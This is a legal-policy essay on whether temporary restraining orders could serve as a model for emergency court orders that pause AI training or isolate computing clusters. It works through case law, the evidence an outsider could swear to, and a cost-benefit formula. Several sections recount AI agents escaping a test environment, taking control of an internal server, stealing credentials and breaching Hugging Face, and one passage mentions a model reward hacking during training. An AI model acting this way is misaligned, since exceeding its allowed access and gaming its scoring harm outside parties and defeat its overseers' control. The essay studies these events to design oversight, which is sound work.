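# Temporary restraining orders as a model for emergency orders that pause AI training or isolate computing clusters

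## What a temporary restraining order does, and what an AI version would have to do

A temporary restraining order (TRO) is a short-term injunction, a court order that forbids or requires specified acts, and it lasts until a judge can hold a proper hearing. The Federal Judicial Center, the research and education agency of the US federal courts, traces injunctions back to the magistrates of ancient Rome and to the English Court of Chancery, which developed them from the late fourteenth century. Judges use injunctions to prevent what lawyers call irreparable harm, which is damage that money would not repair or would come too late to repair. For example, a developer who wrongly knocks down a historic building can pay damages but cannot put the building back, so a judge may stop the demolition first and decide afterwards who was right.

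Some of the harms that people fear from advanced AI look irreparable in the same sense, because a court judgment two years later cannot recall a dangerous model that has already spread to machines around the world. Yet the law has little that resembles a restraining order for AI. In *The Law of Stop*, Perez (2026) surveyed forty instruments of AI governance from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam and found that only seven contain a binding requirement to stop anything, and that no AI-specific American instrument gives anyone the power to halt a system in operation. A restraining order might fill that gap, though it is always one step in a larger legal process.

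### From emergency order to final judgment

In the United States, a person, company or government seeking a TRO files a complaint in a federal district court and asks the judge for the order at the same time. A single judge decides within hours or days. If the matter is urgent enough, the judge may decide ex parte, meaning on the applicant's evidence alone, before hearing the other side. The judge may also require security, which is money or a bond to compensate the restrained party if the order proves wrongful. A federal TRO issued without notice lasts at most 14 days unless the judge extends it.

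A preliminary injunction can then replace the temporary restraining order. Before granting one, the judge gives the other side notice and a chance to present evidence, and applies a four-part test that includes how likely the applicant is to win. The injunction keeps matters in place until the case is decided, which can take years. In the final judgment, the judge may make the injunction permanent if the applicant wins. If the applicant loses, the restraint ends.

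A TRO does not automatically become a preliminary injunction, as the U.S. Supreme Court made clear in *Granny Goose Foods, Inc. v. Teamsters* (1974). In May 1970 a California judge issued a TRO against a union local that was striking against several food companies, and the case then moved to federal court. The strike stopped. When the union struck again on 30 November, the federal trial judge treated the May order as still in force and fined the union $200,000 for criminal contempt, the offence of wilfully disobeying a court. The justices held that the order had expired on its own six months earlier. The burden of justifying a preliminary injunction was on the employers, not the union, and they had never gone on to prove their case for one. The justices added that a judge who wants a longer order has to issue one that clearly says so.

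Two recent lawsuits involving AI companies show how quickly courts can rule on emergency requests. AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* records that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, asked a Minnesota federal court on 29 July 2026 to block a state ban on software that makes fake nude images. The judge refused a TRO two days later, the day before the law took effect, because xAI had waited nearly three months after the law was signed to ask. Such a delay weakens an applicant's claim that the matter is an emergency. The judge also refused a preliminary injunction on 4 September. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*, the AI developer Anthropic sued the Department of War on 9 March 2026 and asked for a TRO against Anthropic's designation as a supply-chain risk. Judge Rita Lin, of the federal court in San Francisco, granted a preliminary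 injunction 17 days later and then suspended it for a week so that the government could appeal.

Other cases take much longer. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Temporary Ban on 'Cameo' Branding Extended in IP Suit* (2025) reports that a judge extended a TRO against OpenAI's use of a product name by 45 days because she would not finish her decision before it expired. In another trademark dispute with OpenAI, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Plaintiff's Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026) came ten months after the TRO. A company can operate for ten months without a product name, but an AI developer that had to keep a large training project idle for that long would probably lose whatever it was competing for, so an AI version could not simply copy how courts handle extensions.

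### A specimen: xAI v. Li

The temporary restraining order (TRO) that Judge Lin signed on 2 September 2025 against Xuechen Li, a former xAI engineer, is a useful example because it deals with digital material that a person can copy in seconds. Reuters' *Musk's xAI wins early order blocking engineer from sharing tech with OpenAI* (2025) reports that xAI accused Li of taking trade secrets to a new job at OpenAI. Li's side got a hearing. According to Bloomberg Law's *Accused X.AI Code Thief Faces Civil Order, Criminal Probe* (2025), his lawyer conceded early on that the court would issue a TRO, but argued that parts of it might force Li to incriminate himself in a possible criminal case.

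The document is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *[Proposed] Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Temporary Restraining Order* (2025). The title includes "Proposed" because American applicants usually give the judge a draft order, and Judge Lin signed this one with modifications. Its main prohibitions bind Li, his agents, employees and partners, and anyone acting in concert with him. OpenAI was not a defendant, and the order affected the company only by restricting what Li could do there.

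The order gave Li three business days to surrender his personal devices and online accounts for a forensic examination of at most 14 days, hand over the passwords, return any papers, and list every place where he had kept xAI's confidential information. He could not use, copy or share that information. To preserve the evidence for the judge, he also could not delete it or wipe the devices that held it. Until xAI confirmed that the material was gone, he could not hold any role involving generative AI at OpenAI or any other competitor, or discuss generative AI with their staff, suppliers or customers.

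Judge Lin also limited the order. Li could buy new devices and open new accounts as long as he transferred nothing from the old ones, and he had to surrender only the accounts and devices he had created or used since joining xAI. He had until the next day to say which parts of the order he refused to obey on grounds of self-incrimination. He had seven days to answer written questions under oath and ten days to sit for questioning by xAI's lawyers.

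The order was to expire at 9:00 p.m. on 7 October 2025 unless the judge extended it or the parties agreed to extend it. It would therefore last five weeks, well past the ordinary 14 days, which Judge Lin justified by the parties' agreement at the hearing and the complexity of the issues. Li was to appear at 10:00 a.m. that day to show cause why the court should not issue a preliminary injunction. Under the Supreme Court's ruling, the burden of proof stays with the applicant even when an order tells the other party to "show cause", a standard phrase that the California judge in the Granny Goose case had also used.

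Any AI version would need to treat two features of the order with care. First, the ban on Li's work lasted until xAI, his opponent, confirmed the deletion, so an interested party partly controlled the length of a severe restriction. Letting a rival developer decide when a paused project was safe to resume would invite abuse. Second, the order settled little. The court found that xAI's evidence met the standard for a TRO, but did not finally decide whether Li had taken anything. xAI's separate suit accusing OpenAI of encouraging such thefts failed for good in June 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026), but that ruling concerned OpenAI's conduct and did not decide the claims against Li.

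### Training runs, checkpoints and clusters

Li's order dealt with files and devices. An AI version would act on a computation while it is under way.

The model behind a chatbot is a very large collection of numbers. A training run is the continuous computation, lasting weeks or months, that sets those numbers. The machines feed in a batch of data, measure how far the model's output falls short, adjust the numbers slightly, and repeat. A single chip would take too long, so the developer uses a cluster, a large group of linked AI chips, usually in one data centre, that works as one machine. With so many parts, something breaks regularly, so engineers save checkpoints at intervals, which are copies of the numbers and whatever else the machines need to resume from that point. If the run crashes at noon and the last checkpoint dates from eleven, the developer loses an hour of computation.

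Checkpoints make a pause order possible. The developer stops the training run and keeps the latest checkpoint unchanged. If the order turns out to be a mistake, the developer can resume the run from that checkpoint. It will have lost time and paid for idle machines, but it will still have its model.

An isolation order cuts a cluster's connections to outside networks, whether or not computation continues inside. It is meant to keep a model from reaching other people's computers and to keep anyone from taking a copy of it. It can be combined with an order to pause training, which would not by itself stop a thief from copying the model from a connected cluster. Isolation alone would allow training to continue, so the model could still become more capable.

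Shutting down a system goes further than pausing training or isolating a cluster. SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed, would have required developers to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" covering the training, the model and every derivative under the developer's control. Because a shutdown can also do damage, the bill would have made developers consider whether one might disrupt critical infrastructure. Perez warns that cutting the electricity, the crudest method, may destroy or corrupt the logs investigators need to work out what happened. A shutdown that wiped the latest checkpoint would also be partly irreversible, and a judge should be reluctant to order anything irreversible on evidence gathered in a few hours.

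AI developers have already imposed milder versions of these measures on themselves. In August 2026 OpenAI paused whatever internal work on its Astra model did not meet strengthened security controls, and moved the model into test environments with restricted network and tool access. Development continued, so this was closer to isolation than to a pause. The same month, Anthropic disclosed that in February it had rolled back the training of a model called Mythos Preview after finding reward hacking, in which a model earns its training score by exploiting flaws in the scoring. A rollback returns to an earlier checkpoint and abandons the later work, so a court that ordered one would be doing more than preserving the status quo. These episodes, which Perez collects, suggest that the engineering is feasible when the developer is willing, but they are weak evidence about a developer who objects.

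### The proposal

An AI version would be an order to pause a training run or isolate a computing cluster, which a judge or an official could issue within hours on preliminary evidence. It would name the particular run or cluster and restrict only what the danger requires. It would expire automatically after a short fixed period. Before then, the developer would get a hearing to respond, and the authority would have to prove its case if it wanted a longer order.

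An emergency power has to be fast enough to matter and still hard to abuse. Acting fast means that one person decides on thin evidence that nobody has contradicted, which makes errors and score-settling more likely. Full hearings guard against both, but a training run could finish before the hearing did. The restraining order deals with this conflict by tying the length of the restraint to the quality of the evidence. Evidence gathered in a few hours can support only a short order, and a longer one requires a hearing where the other side can respond. The United States saw an alternative in June 2026, when Anthropic withdrew two models under a government directive whose text and legal basis remain unpublished.

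Perez examined 1,213 publicly reported cases of harm from AI systems and found that nothing stopped the system in about 80% of them. Where a stop would have been possible, the gap for informational, economic and societal harms was mostly legal, meaning that somebody could have intervened but nobody had clear authority to. For physical harms and for AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, the gap was mostly technical. This split is less certain than the first finding, because the two language models that did the first round of coding agreed on what had stopped the system in about 80% of cases, but on whether a stop had been feasible in only about 60%. If the split holds, an order will not do much when the developer has no means of carrying it out.

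Perez also doubts that courts are quick enough. They mostly act after an incident, they depend on a claimant coming forward, and in his view they are least able to deal with a catastrophe that unfolds faster than a judge can act. An incident in July 2026 supports his view. OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. Until then, an applicant could not have told a judge which developer to restrain.

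The objection has less force against a pause order. A training run that lasts for months gives a court time to act if someone with standing to sue knows what is wrong with it, and a company's outside evaluators or its own staff might know. Isolation orders are harder because they will often be needed when an intrusion is already in progress. The operator's own engineers will then have to act first, and an order can at best keep the connections closed while a judge finds out what happened.

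For either order to work, a number of parts have to work together:

- A judge has to be able to act before the developer is heard when a warning would defeat the order, with safeguards against a one-sided story.
- The judge needs a test for weighing an uncertain disaster against the certain cost of stopping.
- The applicant needs a legal claim, because a court does not restrain people merely for doing something dangerous.
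- Somebody has to say which state of affairs the order preserves, when a model in training changes from one hour to the next.
- The order has to expire on a fixed date, and the hearing has to decide something definite before it does.
- The people who run the machines have to comply, and where they refuse, somebody else has to be able to disconnect the cluster.
- Legislators have to choose between a judge who decides beforehand and an agency that orders first and faces a court afterwards, and the directive and bills of 2026 already show some of their preferences.
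- Developers need a remedy when the order is mistaken, or when the motive behind it is political.

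## Getting an order before the other side is heard

A federal judge may issue a temporary restraining order without notifying the other side only if the applicant meets the two conditions in Rule 65(b)(1) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure.

A judge can grant a temporary restraining order before hearing the other side only if the applicant presents specific facts in an affidavit (a written statement its author swears is true) or a verified complaint (one whose contents the plaintiff has sworn to). Swearing that "this model is dangerous" would not be enough, even for an eminent expert. An engineer could instead show the judge what to stop by swearing that an AI agent opened a connection to an outside computer at 2:10 p.m., that the operator restarted the same test at 3 p.m., and that the test will run until morning.

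Under the rule, as a law firm paraphrases it in Florida Justice's *Fed. R. Civ. P. 65*, those facts must show that immediate and irreparable injury will occur before the other side can be heard. This is a strict test because a hearing can be a phone call with both lawyers, so the harm has to come before the judge could arrange one. If it is Monday and a developer plans to resume a risky training run on Thursday, the judge can hear the developer on Tuesday. The injury must also be the applicant's own, both in the federal rule and in similar rules such as Tennessee Courts' *Rule 65. Injunctions*. This is a difficulty for a private applicant who fears harm to the public at large.

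The second condition is that the applicant's lawyer must certify in writing what she did to notify the other side and why the judge should not require notice. She may have telephoned and reached nobody. Or she may believe that a warning would trigger the harm, for instance because an engineer could copy a model's weights (the numbers set during training) within minutes of learning about the lawsuit.

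Neither excuse will often apply to a large AI developer, which has lawyers on staff and someone on call at night. Even an hour's notice would count. The applicant might have a better reason to avoid a particular channel. According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, the agents that attacked Hugging Face obtained working tokens for its internal messaging platform, so a warning posted there might have reached the agents as well as the staff. A lawyer worried about this could phone the company's general counsel instead.

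### Carroll v. Princess Anne and the duty of candour

The leading case on officials who skipped this step is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Carroll v. Princess Anne* (1968). On the evening of 6 August 1966 the National States Rights Party, a white supremacist organisation, held a rally near the courthouse in Princess Anne, Maryland. The speeches were racist and threatening, the crowd grew from about 50 to about 150, and the authorities brought in about 60 state police. The speakers announced another rally for the next night.

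The next day local officials went to a county judge, who barred the party for ten days from holding rallies that would "tend to disturb and endanger the citizens of the County". Nobody told the party about the application, although the officials had written in their petition that Carroll and the others were in that county or a neighbouring one. Officers served the order on some of them at 6:10 that evening, and the rally did not take place.

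The justices set the order aside, without dissent, because of how it was issued, and did not decide whether the rally was dangerous enough to ban. A judge who hears only one side lacks the usual means of finding out what is true, and a footnote warns against relying on the officials' account alone because officials have interests of their own. The justices also thought that one-sided hearings produce badly drawn orders, since the person being restrained can often explain what narrower restriction would be enough. Maryland law let the party ask for a hearing on two days' notice, but the rally was planned for the night of the order. The justices left open the possibility that a judge could issue an order without hearing the other side if the applicant could not reach them.

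Carroll's holding covers only speech. A developer would probably argue that training a model is a form of expression, which would be a stretch for a computation that nobody outside the company has seen. But Carroll's reasoning about clumsy orders fits computing clusters well. A victim who knows only that some company's agents are attacking it would ask the judge to stop everything. An engineer for the developer, on the same call, could say which test is responsible, which cluster it runs on, and that a second, unrelated cluster is serving paying customers. The developer is also better off than the political party in Carroll was, because a paused training run can resume from its checkpoint after a hearing two days later, while a rally that misses its night is lost.

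When the judge does hear only one side, much depends on the applicant's honesty. The American Bar Association's model rules of professional conduct require a lawyer who appears without an opponent to disclose every material fact she knows, including facts that hurt her client. A lawyer seeking a pause order would have to tell the judge if she knew that the developer had already stopped the run, or that her client competed with the developer. But the duty covers only what she knows, so if the decisive facts are in the developer's logs, a candid applicant may still give the judge a misleading picture.

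### Twenty-three hours in April 2025

Larger federal courts keep a judge on duty for emergencies outside office hours, and a judge can hear the lawyers by telephone. The U.S. Supreme Court case *A. A. R. P. v. Trump* (2025) shows how fast, and how uncomfortably, the whole system can move. The government was using the Alien Enemies Act, a wartime statute, to remove Venezuelans it had identified as gang members. Detainees in northern Texas asked a federal judge for a TRO, and he refused on 17 April 2025. Hours later, by the detainees' account, officers gave them removal notices and told them they would leave "tonight or tomorrow".

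Their lawyers filed a new emergency motion at 12:34 a.m. Central time on Good Friday, 18 April. The judge gave the government 24 hours to respond. At 12:48 p.m. the lawyers asked him to rule or hold a conference by 1:30, and at 3:02 p.m. they treated his silence as a refusal and appealed. They also applied to the Supreme Court and went back to a judge in Washington who was handling a related case, J.G.G. v. Trump. He held a hearing that evening but concluded that he had no power to help. The government's lawyer promised him that nobody would leave that day, but reserved the right to remove people the next.

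The U.S. Supreme Court's *Order in Pending Case* (2025) told the government "not to remove any member of the putative class of detainees" until further order. The justices understood that removals could begin any time after midnight in Texas, and they issued the order at 11:52 p.m. there, 23 hours and 18 minutes after the emergency motion. The order is a single paragraph without reasons. According to the docket, the U.S. Supreme Court's *No. 24A1007* (2025), the government filed its response after the order, later the same day in Washington.

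The justices issued this order under the All Writs Act, which lets a court issue orders that protect its power to decide a case, rather than as a TRO under Rule 65. The government also already knew about the litigation. But the justices were acting on one side's papers about a harm they could not undo, and Alito (2025), in a dissent in *A.A.R.P. v. Trump* that Justice Thomas joined, objected that they had not heard from the other side. He wrote that the Court had acted within eight hours of receiving the application, without waiting for the appeals court and on "dubious factual support". He also pointed out that a government lawyer had just told another court that no removals were planned for that day or the next.

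In May the majority answered him, holding that the trial judge had in effect refused the order by not acting for 14 hours and 28 minutes while people were about to suffer irreparable harm, so the detainees could appeal. It also accepted thin evidence, reasoning that emergency relief has always rested on less complete evidence than a trial. The detainees had attached four declarations. In one, a lawyer passed on what a detainee said immigration officers had told him. In another, the director of a nonprofit described conversations with detainees' families and linked to a video. Later evidence suggested that the government had driven detainees to an airport on the afternoon of 18 April and then taken them back.

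If second-hand reports from a detention centre can support an overnight order, an evaluator's account of what an engineer told her perhaps can too. The AI applicant's evidence could be weaker, though. The detainees knew who was about to harm them, how, and roughly when, while an outsider in an AI emergency might know none of that. The government also did not contest the detainees' description of the notices.

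### What an outsider could swear to

The developer holds the logs of its own training runs and tests, so an outsider's affidavit has to rely on the victim's own records, a staff member willing to talk, an evaluator with access, or the developer's public statements.

Florida's attorney general has tried using public statements as evidence. Tom's Hardware's *Florida attorney general asks judge to bar OpenAI* describes his September 2026 motion for a temporary injunction against developing new models without independent approval. It quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, telling the UN Security Council that the company should not train models without an extremely strong case that people can keep them under control. It also quotes a new board member on "a meaningful risk" of losing control of AI in the near term. These admissions might carry weight at a full hearing. But they describe a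 general danger without identifying a particular training run, cluster or time, and Rule 65(b)(1) requires specific facts about harm that will happen before OpenAI can answer.

### The attack on Hugging Face, date by date

The July 2026 attack allows a harder test because OpenAI has published a timeline of it to the minute. OpenAI's agents were taking ExploitGym, a benchmark of how well models find and exploit security flaws, and broke into Hugging Face to look for material that would help them with it.

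The first people who could have sworn a useful affidavit worked at OpenAI. On 26 May an internal team saw an agent using the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm, which staff traced to ExploitGym, and they advised that the test did not need to stop. On 5 July, after an outage, responders found that agents had taken administrator-level control of Artifactory, an internal server that supplied software to the test machines. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as several warning signs that the company missed or failed to act on.

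An employee with that record could have asked a judge on 5 July, six days before the attack, to isolate the cluster, but no regulator or outside company could have. The employee might well have lost, because OpenAI would have truthfully told the judge that it had taken the server offline, cancelled the agents' credentials and begun to rebuild. OpenAI resumed its cyber tests on 7 July, and the agents were back on the internet at 00:06 UTC on 8 July. A judge who held a full hearing with both sides on 6 July could therefore have made the wrong decision in good faith.

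The attack ran from Saturday 11 July to Monday 13 July. The agents took the first secrets from Hugging Face's servers at 04:38 UTC on Saturday and ran their first commands there at 16:07. Less than 13 hours later, they had administrator access across several clusters. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on Thursday 16 July, dates the detection to "earlier this week", so its staff probably learned of the intrusion only as the weekend ended.

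At that point Hugging Face could easily have met the rule's first condition. It could swear that an intruder was moving through its clusters with stolen credentials, and support this with a log of more than 17,000 events. It could not identify the intruder, but American courts accept suits against unnamed "John Doe" defendants, and a judge might have ordered the public services where the intruder kept its instructions to close the accounts. However, Hugging Face's own engineers were already shutting the intruder out, and no regulator yet had anything to tell a judge. OpenAI's staff had the relevant logs but had not connected them with Hugging Face.

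By 16 July the evidence had improved, but the case for an order had weakened. Hugging Face announced that it had closed the holes, rebuilt the affected machines and reported the matter to law enforcement. It did not know which model the attacker had used, or whether a company hosted that model or anybody could download it. So it could not name a defendant or prove that it still faced immediate harm. A regulator knew what was in the blog post. Four days later, Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) still identified the attacker only as an "AI agent framework".

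By its own account, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July to ask, as a customer, whether the breach had affected its data. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), which draws on a talk OpenAI gave at a security conference, dates the contact to 16 July. On either date, each company held half of the evidence and neither realized it.

At 12:03 UTC on Sunday 19 July, OpenAI's monitoring tool raised another alarm, about agents inside OpenAI's own systems. At 14:43 agents used stolen credentials to read 956 of the company's stored secrets. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37. OpenAI could have given a judge a lot of information during those five and a half hours, but it did not need a judge's permission to stop its own test.

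On 20 July, OpenAI told Hugging Face that it had found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asked it to cancel them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them during its own investigation, and said it had also found the name of OpenAI's Artifactory server. From that day, Hugging Face could have applied for an order naming OpenAI as the defendant and sworn that the credentials matched. A regulator could have applied on 21 July, when OpenAI (2026) published its first account.

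An order at that stage would have told OpenAI to keep the test off, isolate the research cluster and preserve the logs and the model's checkpoints. OpenAI's lawyers would have replied that the company had blocked ExploitGym on 20 July and cut the test machines' outbound connections. A judge might then have decided that the emergency was over, but part of it remained. OpenAI did not report until 23 July that it had shut down the work involving that family of models, and it did not stop all training and use of the main model until 25 July. On 29 July it found and shut down a checkpoint that it had missed. No outsider could have sworn to any of this, but a judge could still have required OpenAI to list under oath every copy that was running, much as Judge Lin required Li to list every place where he had kept xAI's files.

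Outsiders remained badly informed for weeks. On 24 July, according to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026), neither OpenAI nor Hugging Face had given the exact date of the attack, and OpenAI's president had dodged journalists' questions the day before. In *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, Schneier (2026) imagines a worse case, in which the model belonged to a Chinese company. Hugging Face would then have known which company was responsible, but an American judge very likely could not have compelled anyone there to act.

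### Where the time went

| Step | Start | End | Time taken |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agents regain internet access, then take first secrets from Hugging Face | 8 July, 00:06 | 11 July, 04:38 | 3 days, 4½ hours |
| First secrets taken, then Hugging Face's public disclosure | 11 July, 04:38 | 16 July | about 5 days |
| Disclosure, then attribution to OpenAI | 16 July | 20 July | about 4 days |
| OpenAI's alert, then first steps to stop the test | 19 July, 12:03 | 19 July, 17:37 | 5 hours, 34 minutes |
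| Emergency motion, then Supreme Court order in A.A.R.P. | 18 April, 00:34 | 18 April, 23:52 | 23 hours, 18 minutes |

(The July times are UTC and the April times are Central.)

Most of the delay in July came before any lawyer could have started work. Detection took days, and attribution took days more. Earlier, OpenAI's staff had seen the alarm of 27 June and let the test continue. Drafting was a small part of the delay in A.A.R.P., where the lawyers filed their motion within hours of the removal notices. An AI applicant would need longer because an expert has to explain the machines, but probably less than a day if the expert is already available.

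Even with perfect attribution, a court would not always have been fast enough. The agents spread through Hugging Face's clusters in less than 13 hours, while the Supreme Court's unusually fast overnight order came almost twice that long after the first motion. An isolation order sought at 16:07 on the Saturday would have come after the damage was done.

A duty to report incidents would help with attribution, depending on what triggers it and how long the developer has to report. American state AI laws already impose duties to report, assess or disclose, as Perez observes. If the duty covered only harm to outsiders, OpenAI would have had nothing to report before 20 July, because it did not know of any. If it covered a model's escape from its test environment, OpenAI would have had to report what it found on 5 July. With a 72-hour deadline, the report would have been due by 8 July, three days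 before the attack. With a 15-day deadline, it would have been due by 20 July, the day OpenAI worked out the attribution itself.

An office that received such reports could also compare them. Hugging Face told law enforcement about its intruder, and its investigation found the name of an OpenAI server. An office with both companies' reports might have matched them without waiting for OpenAI to ask about credentials. The number of reports would be a problem, though. Tom's Hardware mentions reports that OpenAI and Anthropic are investigating tens of thousands of incidents between them, and an office that received all of those would need a way to find the one that mattered.

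Outside evaluators who work permanently inside a developer would address the failure in decision-making on 27 June, because they could have seen the same alarm and disagreed with the staff. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed embedding evaluators in this way, and Altman committed OpenAI to it. Their usefulness to a court would depend on their contracts. After the attack OpenAI invited two independent research firms, METR and Redwood Research, to analyse it, but according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) it asked them to look only at the events of 7 to 13 July. This excluded the alarm of 27 June, the discovery of 5 July and the second break-in on 19 July. Evaluators who need the developer's permission to look, or to speak, cannot be relied on to swear an affidavit against it. Perez proposes making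 their access to the evidence enforceable by law, and a right to testify would be a sensible addition.

Prepared affidavits would save the least time, though they are inexpensive. An evaluator could write in advance, and keep current, the parts that do not depend on the emergency: where the developer's clusters are, who can disconnect them, how often the engineers save checkpoints and what a pause would cost. The evaluator would then only have to add the specific facts of the emergency, which the rule does not allow anyone to prepare beforehand. A legislature could go further and let an official act first and apply to a judge afterwards, as American law does for emergency foreign-intelligence surveillance.

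### Telephoning the developer first

A willing developer can stop a test faster than a court can order it to. OpenAI's staff began stopping the ExploitGym runs five and a half hours after the alert, without a court order, and the company has since set itself a tighter rule. It now expects its teams to pause the activity if they receive a serious alert and cannot establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. A judge would not rule that quickly. OpenAI also says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach, but that is its own judgement, made with hindsight, and in June people decided to carry on after the alarm. Direct contact between the two companies identified the attacker on 20 July, after separate investigations had not.

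This is a strong argument for telephoning before going to court. It assumes that the caller knows whom to call, which Hugging Face did not on 16 July, and that the person who answers makes the right decision. A pause agreed by telephone also leaves the developer in control of when it ends. When OpenAI suspended training of its most capable models in September, its spokesperson said that it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards in place", and nobody outside the company had a say in that. The justices in A.A.R.P. had a comparable promise from the government's lawyer, which covered one day. Vladeck, in *The Supreme Court's Late-Night Alien Enemy Act Intervention*, reads their order as a sign that they were no longer willing to rely on such assurances.

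An applicant's lawyer has to call the developer before seeking an order, because she must certify what she did to give notice. If the developer agrees to stop, the lawyers can write down which training run or cluster the agreement covers and how long it lasts, and ask the judge to sign it as an order. If the developer refuses or does not answer, the applicant's lawyer puts the time of the call in her certificate and asks the judge to act without hearing from the developer.

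## The test a judge applies, worked through with numbers

Once the applicant has sworn to her facts, the judge has to decide whether they justify an order. Federal judges use a four-part test, which the U.S. Supreme Court set out in a dispute about naval sonar and whales. Justia's *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council, Inc* (2008) reproduces the opinion. An applicant must establish that:

- she is likely to win the case;
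- she is likely to suffer irreparable harm if the judge does not act now;
- the balance of equities, roughly the harm that granting or refusing the order would do to each side, tips in her favour;
- the order is in the public interest.

Winter concerned a preliminary injunction, but judges generally ask the same questions before granting a temporary restraining order.

### Sonar, whales and the word "likely"

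The U.S. Navy used sonar off southern California to train sailors to find submarines. Environmental groups sued, arguing that the Navy should first have prepared a full study of the effects on whales and other marine mammals. The trial judge ordered the Navy to turn off the sonar whenever a marine mammal came within 2,200 yards, and to lower its power in certain sea conditions. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, upheld the order, reasoning that applicants with a strong legal case need to show only a "possibility" of irreparable harm.

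The justices called that standard too lenient and required the applicant to show that the harm is likely. They reasoned that an injunction before trial is an extraordinary remedy, which a judge may grant only on a clear showing that the applicant is entitled to it. They also quoted a legal treatise that rules out injunctions against "some remote future injury".

The Navy won because of the burden on its training, not because of this correction. The lower courts had already found harm to the animals almost certain, and the Ninth Circuit had counted 564 physical injuries and 170,000 disturbances from the Navy's own figures. But senior officers swore that crews could not train realistically under the two restrictions, and the justices accepted their word.

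A developer opposing a pause order would borrow several of the Navy's arguments. The Ninth Circuit had dismissed the officers' worries as speculative because the Navy had never trained under such restrictions, but the justices answered that defendants almost always lack such experience when a court is asked to change their conduct. A developer's engineers could therefore give sworn predictions of the harm a pause would do, although a company should expect less deference than an admiral. The Ninth Circuit had also noted that the Navy turned off its sonar 27 times in earlier exercises, but the justices accepted the Navy's explanation that it did so only when nothing important was happening. Similarly, the pauses that OpenAI and Anthropic imposed on themselves in 2026 do not prove that a compulsory pause would do little harm, because the companies chose when to pause.

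The justices also required less certainty about harm to the Navy than about harm to the applicants. They did not ask how likely an enemy submarine was to attack a badly trained fleet, and they said the Navy could object before it became unable to train. Only the applicant has to show that her harm is likely. A developer could argue that a pause would let a foreign rival get ahead, and a judge could count that harm even if it was far from certain.

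One passage helps the applicant. The justices thought it relevant that the Navy was not starting "a new type of activity with completely unknown effects", since it had used sonar in those waters for 40 years without a documented injury. Training a model more capable than any before it looks much more like such an activity. But the justices were explaining an environmental statute meant to make agencies gather information, so the passage only weakly supports a lawsuit under another law.

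### The sliding scale

Some appeals courts let strength on one part of the test make up for weakness on another. On this sliding scale, the more likely an applicant is to win, the less heavily the harms need to weigh in her favour. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, dissenting in Winter, would also have let a very strong legal case make up for a lower likelihood of harm.

In Winter, the justices ruled out accepting a merely possible harm because the applicant's case is strong, but they did not rule out accepting a weaker case when the balance of harms is very lopsided. The Ninth Circuit still lets an applicant succeed by raising serious questions about the law if the hardships tip sharply in her favour, though she must also show that irreparable harm is likely. Akin Gump's *United States Supreme Court Tightens Standard for Preliminary and Permanent Injunctions* (2008), a law firm note published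 a month after the ruling, therefore read Winter too broadly when it took the case as rejecting the sliding scale.

This matters for AI because OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters in San Francisco, within the Ninth Circuit. An applicant there could get a pause order with an uncertain legal claim, but would have much more trouble if it were unclear whether an accident would happen.

### Judge Posner's formula

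The sliding scale has a mathematical version. Posner (1986), in *American Hospital Supply Corporation v. Hospital Products Limited*, reasoned that a judge who has to act on incomplete evidence should choose whichever course makes her mistakes least costly. She can make a mistake by refusing an order to an applicant who later wins, or by granting one to an applicant who later loses. She should grant the order if

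P × Hp > (1 − P) × Hd

P is the probability that the applicant (the plaintiff) will win at trial. Hp is the irreparable harm to the applicant if the judge refuses the order, and Hd is the irreparable harm to the defendant if the judge grants it. Harm to outsiders is added to Hp if refusing the order would cause it, and to Hd if granting the order would. If the applicant has a 40% chance of winning, Hp has to be more than one and a half times Hd for the judge to grant the order.

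Posner's case shows how large Hd can be. A manufacturer of surgical staplers told dealers that its main distributor no longer represented it, and the distributor sued. The trial judge granted a TRO on 19 June 1985 and required $5 million in security. The manufacturer, already in financial trouble, dismissed its employees and by 25 June was in receivership. The judge then applied the same four-part test again and granted a preliminary injunction, which Posner's court upheld. The distributor was holding between $10 million and almost $30 million of unsold stock and could not expect to collect damages from an insolvent company. Judge Luther Swygert, dissenting, thought the injunction might have helped destroy a company whose value no bond could measure. A pause of a few days might likewise ruin an AI start-up with a single cluster and impatient lenders, though a large developer would survive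 it.

### A 72-hour pause

Suppose a developer is training a model on 100,000 chips that each cost $2 an hour, and an applicant asks a judge to pause the run for 72 hours. The idle chips would cost 72 × 100,000 × $2, or $14.4 million. Suppose also that the accident the applicant fears would cost $10 billion, and that she has an even chance of winning her case, so P is 0.5.

Hp should account for the chance of an accident. If the pause reduces that chance by q, then Hp is q × $10 billion. With P at 0.5, the judge only has to compare the two harms, so she should order the pause if q × $10 billion is more than $14.4 million, which means q is above 0.144%, or about 1 in 700. If the pause would cost $500 million, perhaps because the developer would miss a product launch or lose customers, q has to exceed 5%.

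The table shows the smallest q at which the formula still supports a pause. It includes a pause for the full 14 days of an ordinary TRO.

| Chance that the applicant wins (P) | 72 hours of idle chips, $14.4 million | 14 days of idle chips, $67.2 million | A pause costing $500 million |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 1.3% | 6.0% | 45% |
| 25% | 0.43% | 2.0% | 15% |
| 50% | 0.14% | 0.67% | 5% |
| 90% | 0.016% | 0.075% | 0.56% |

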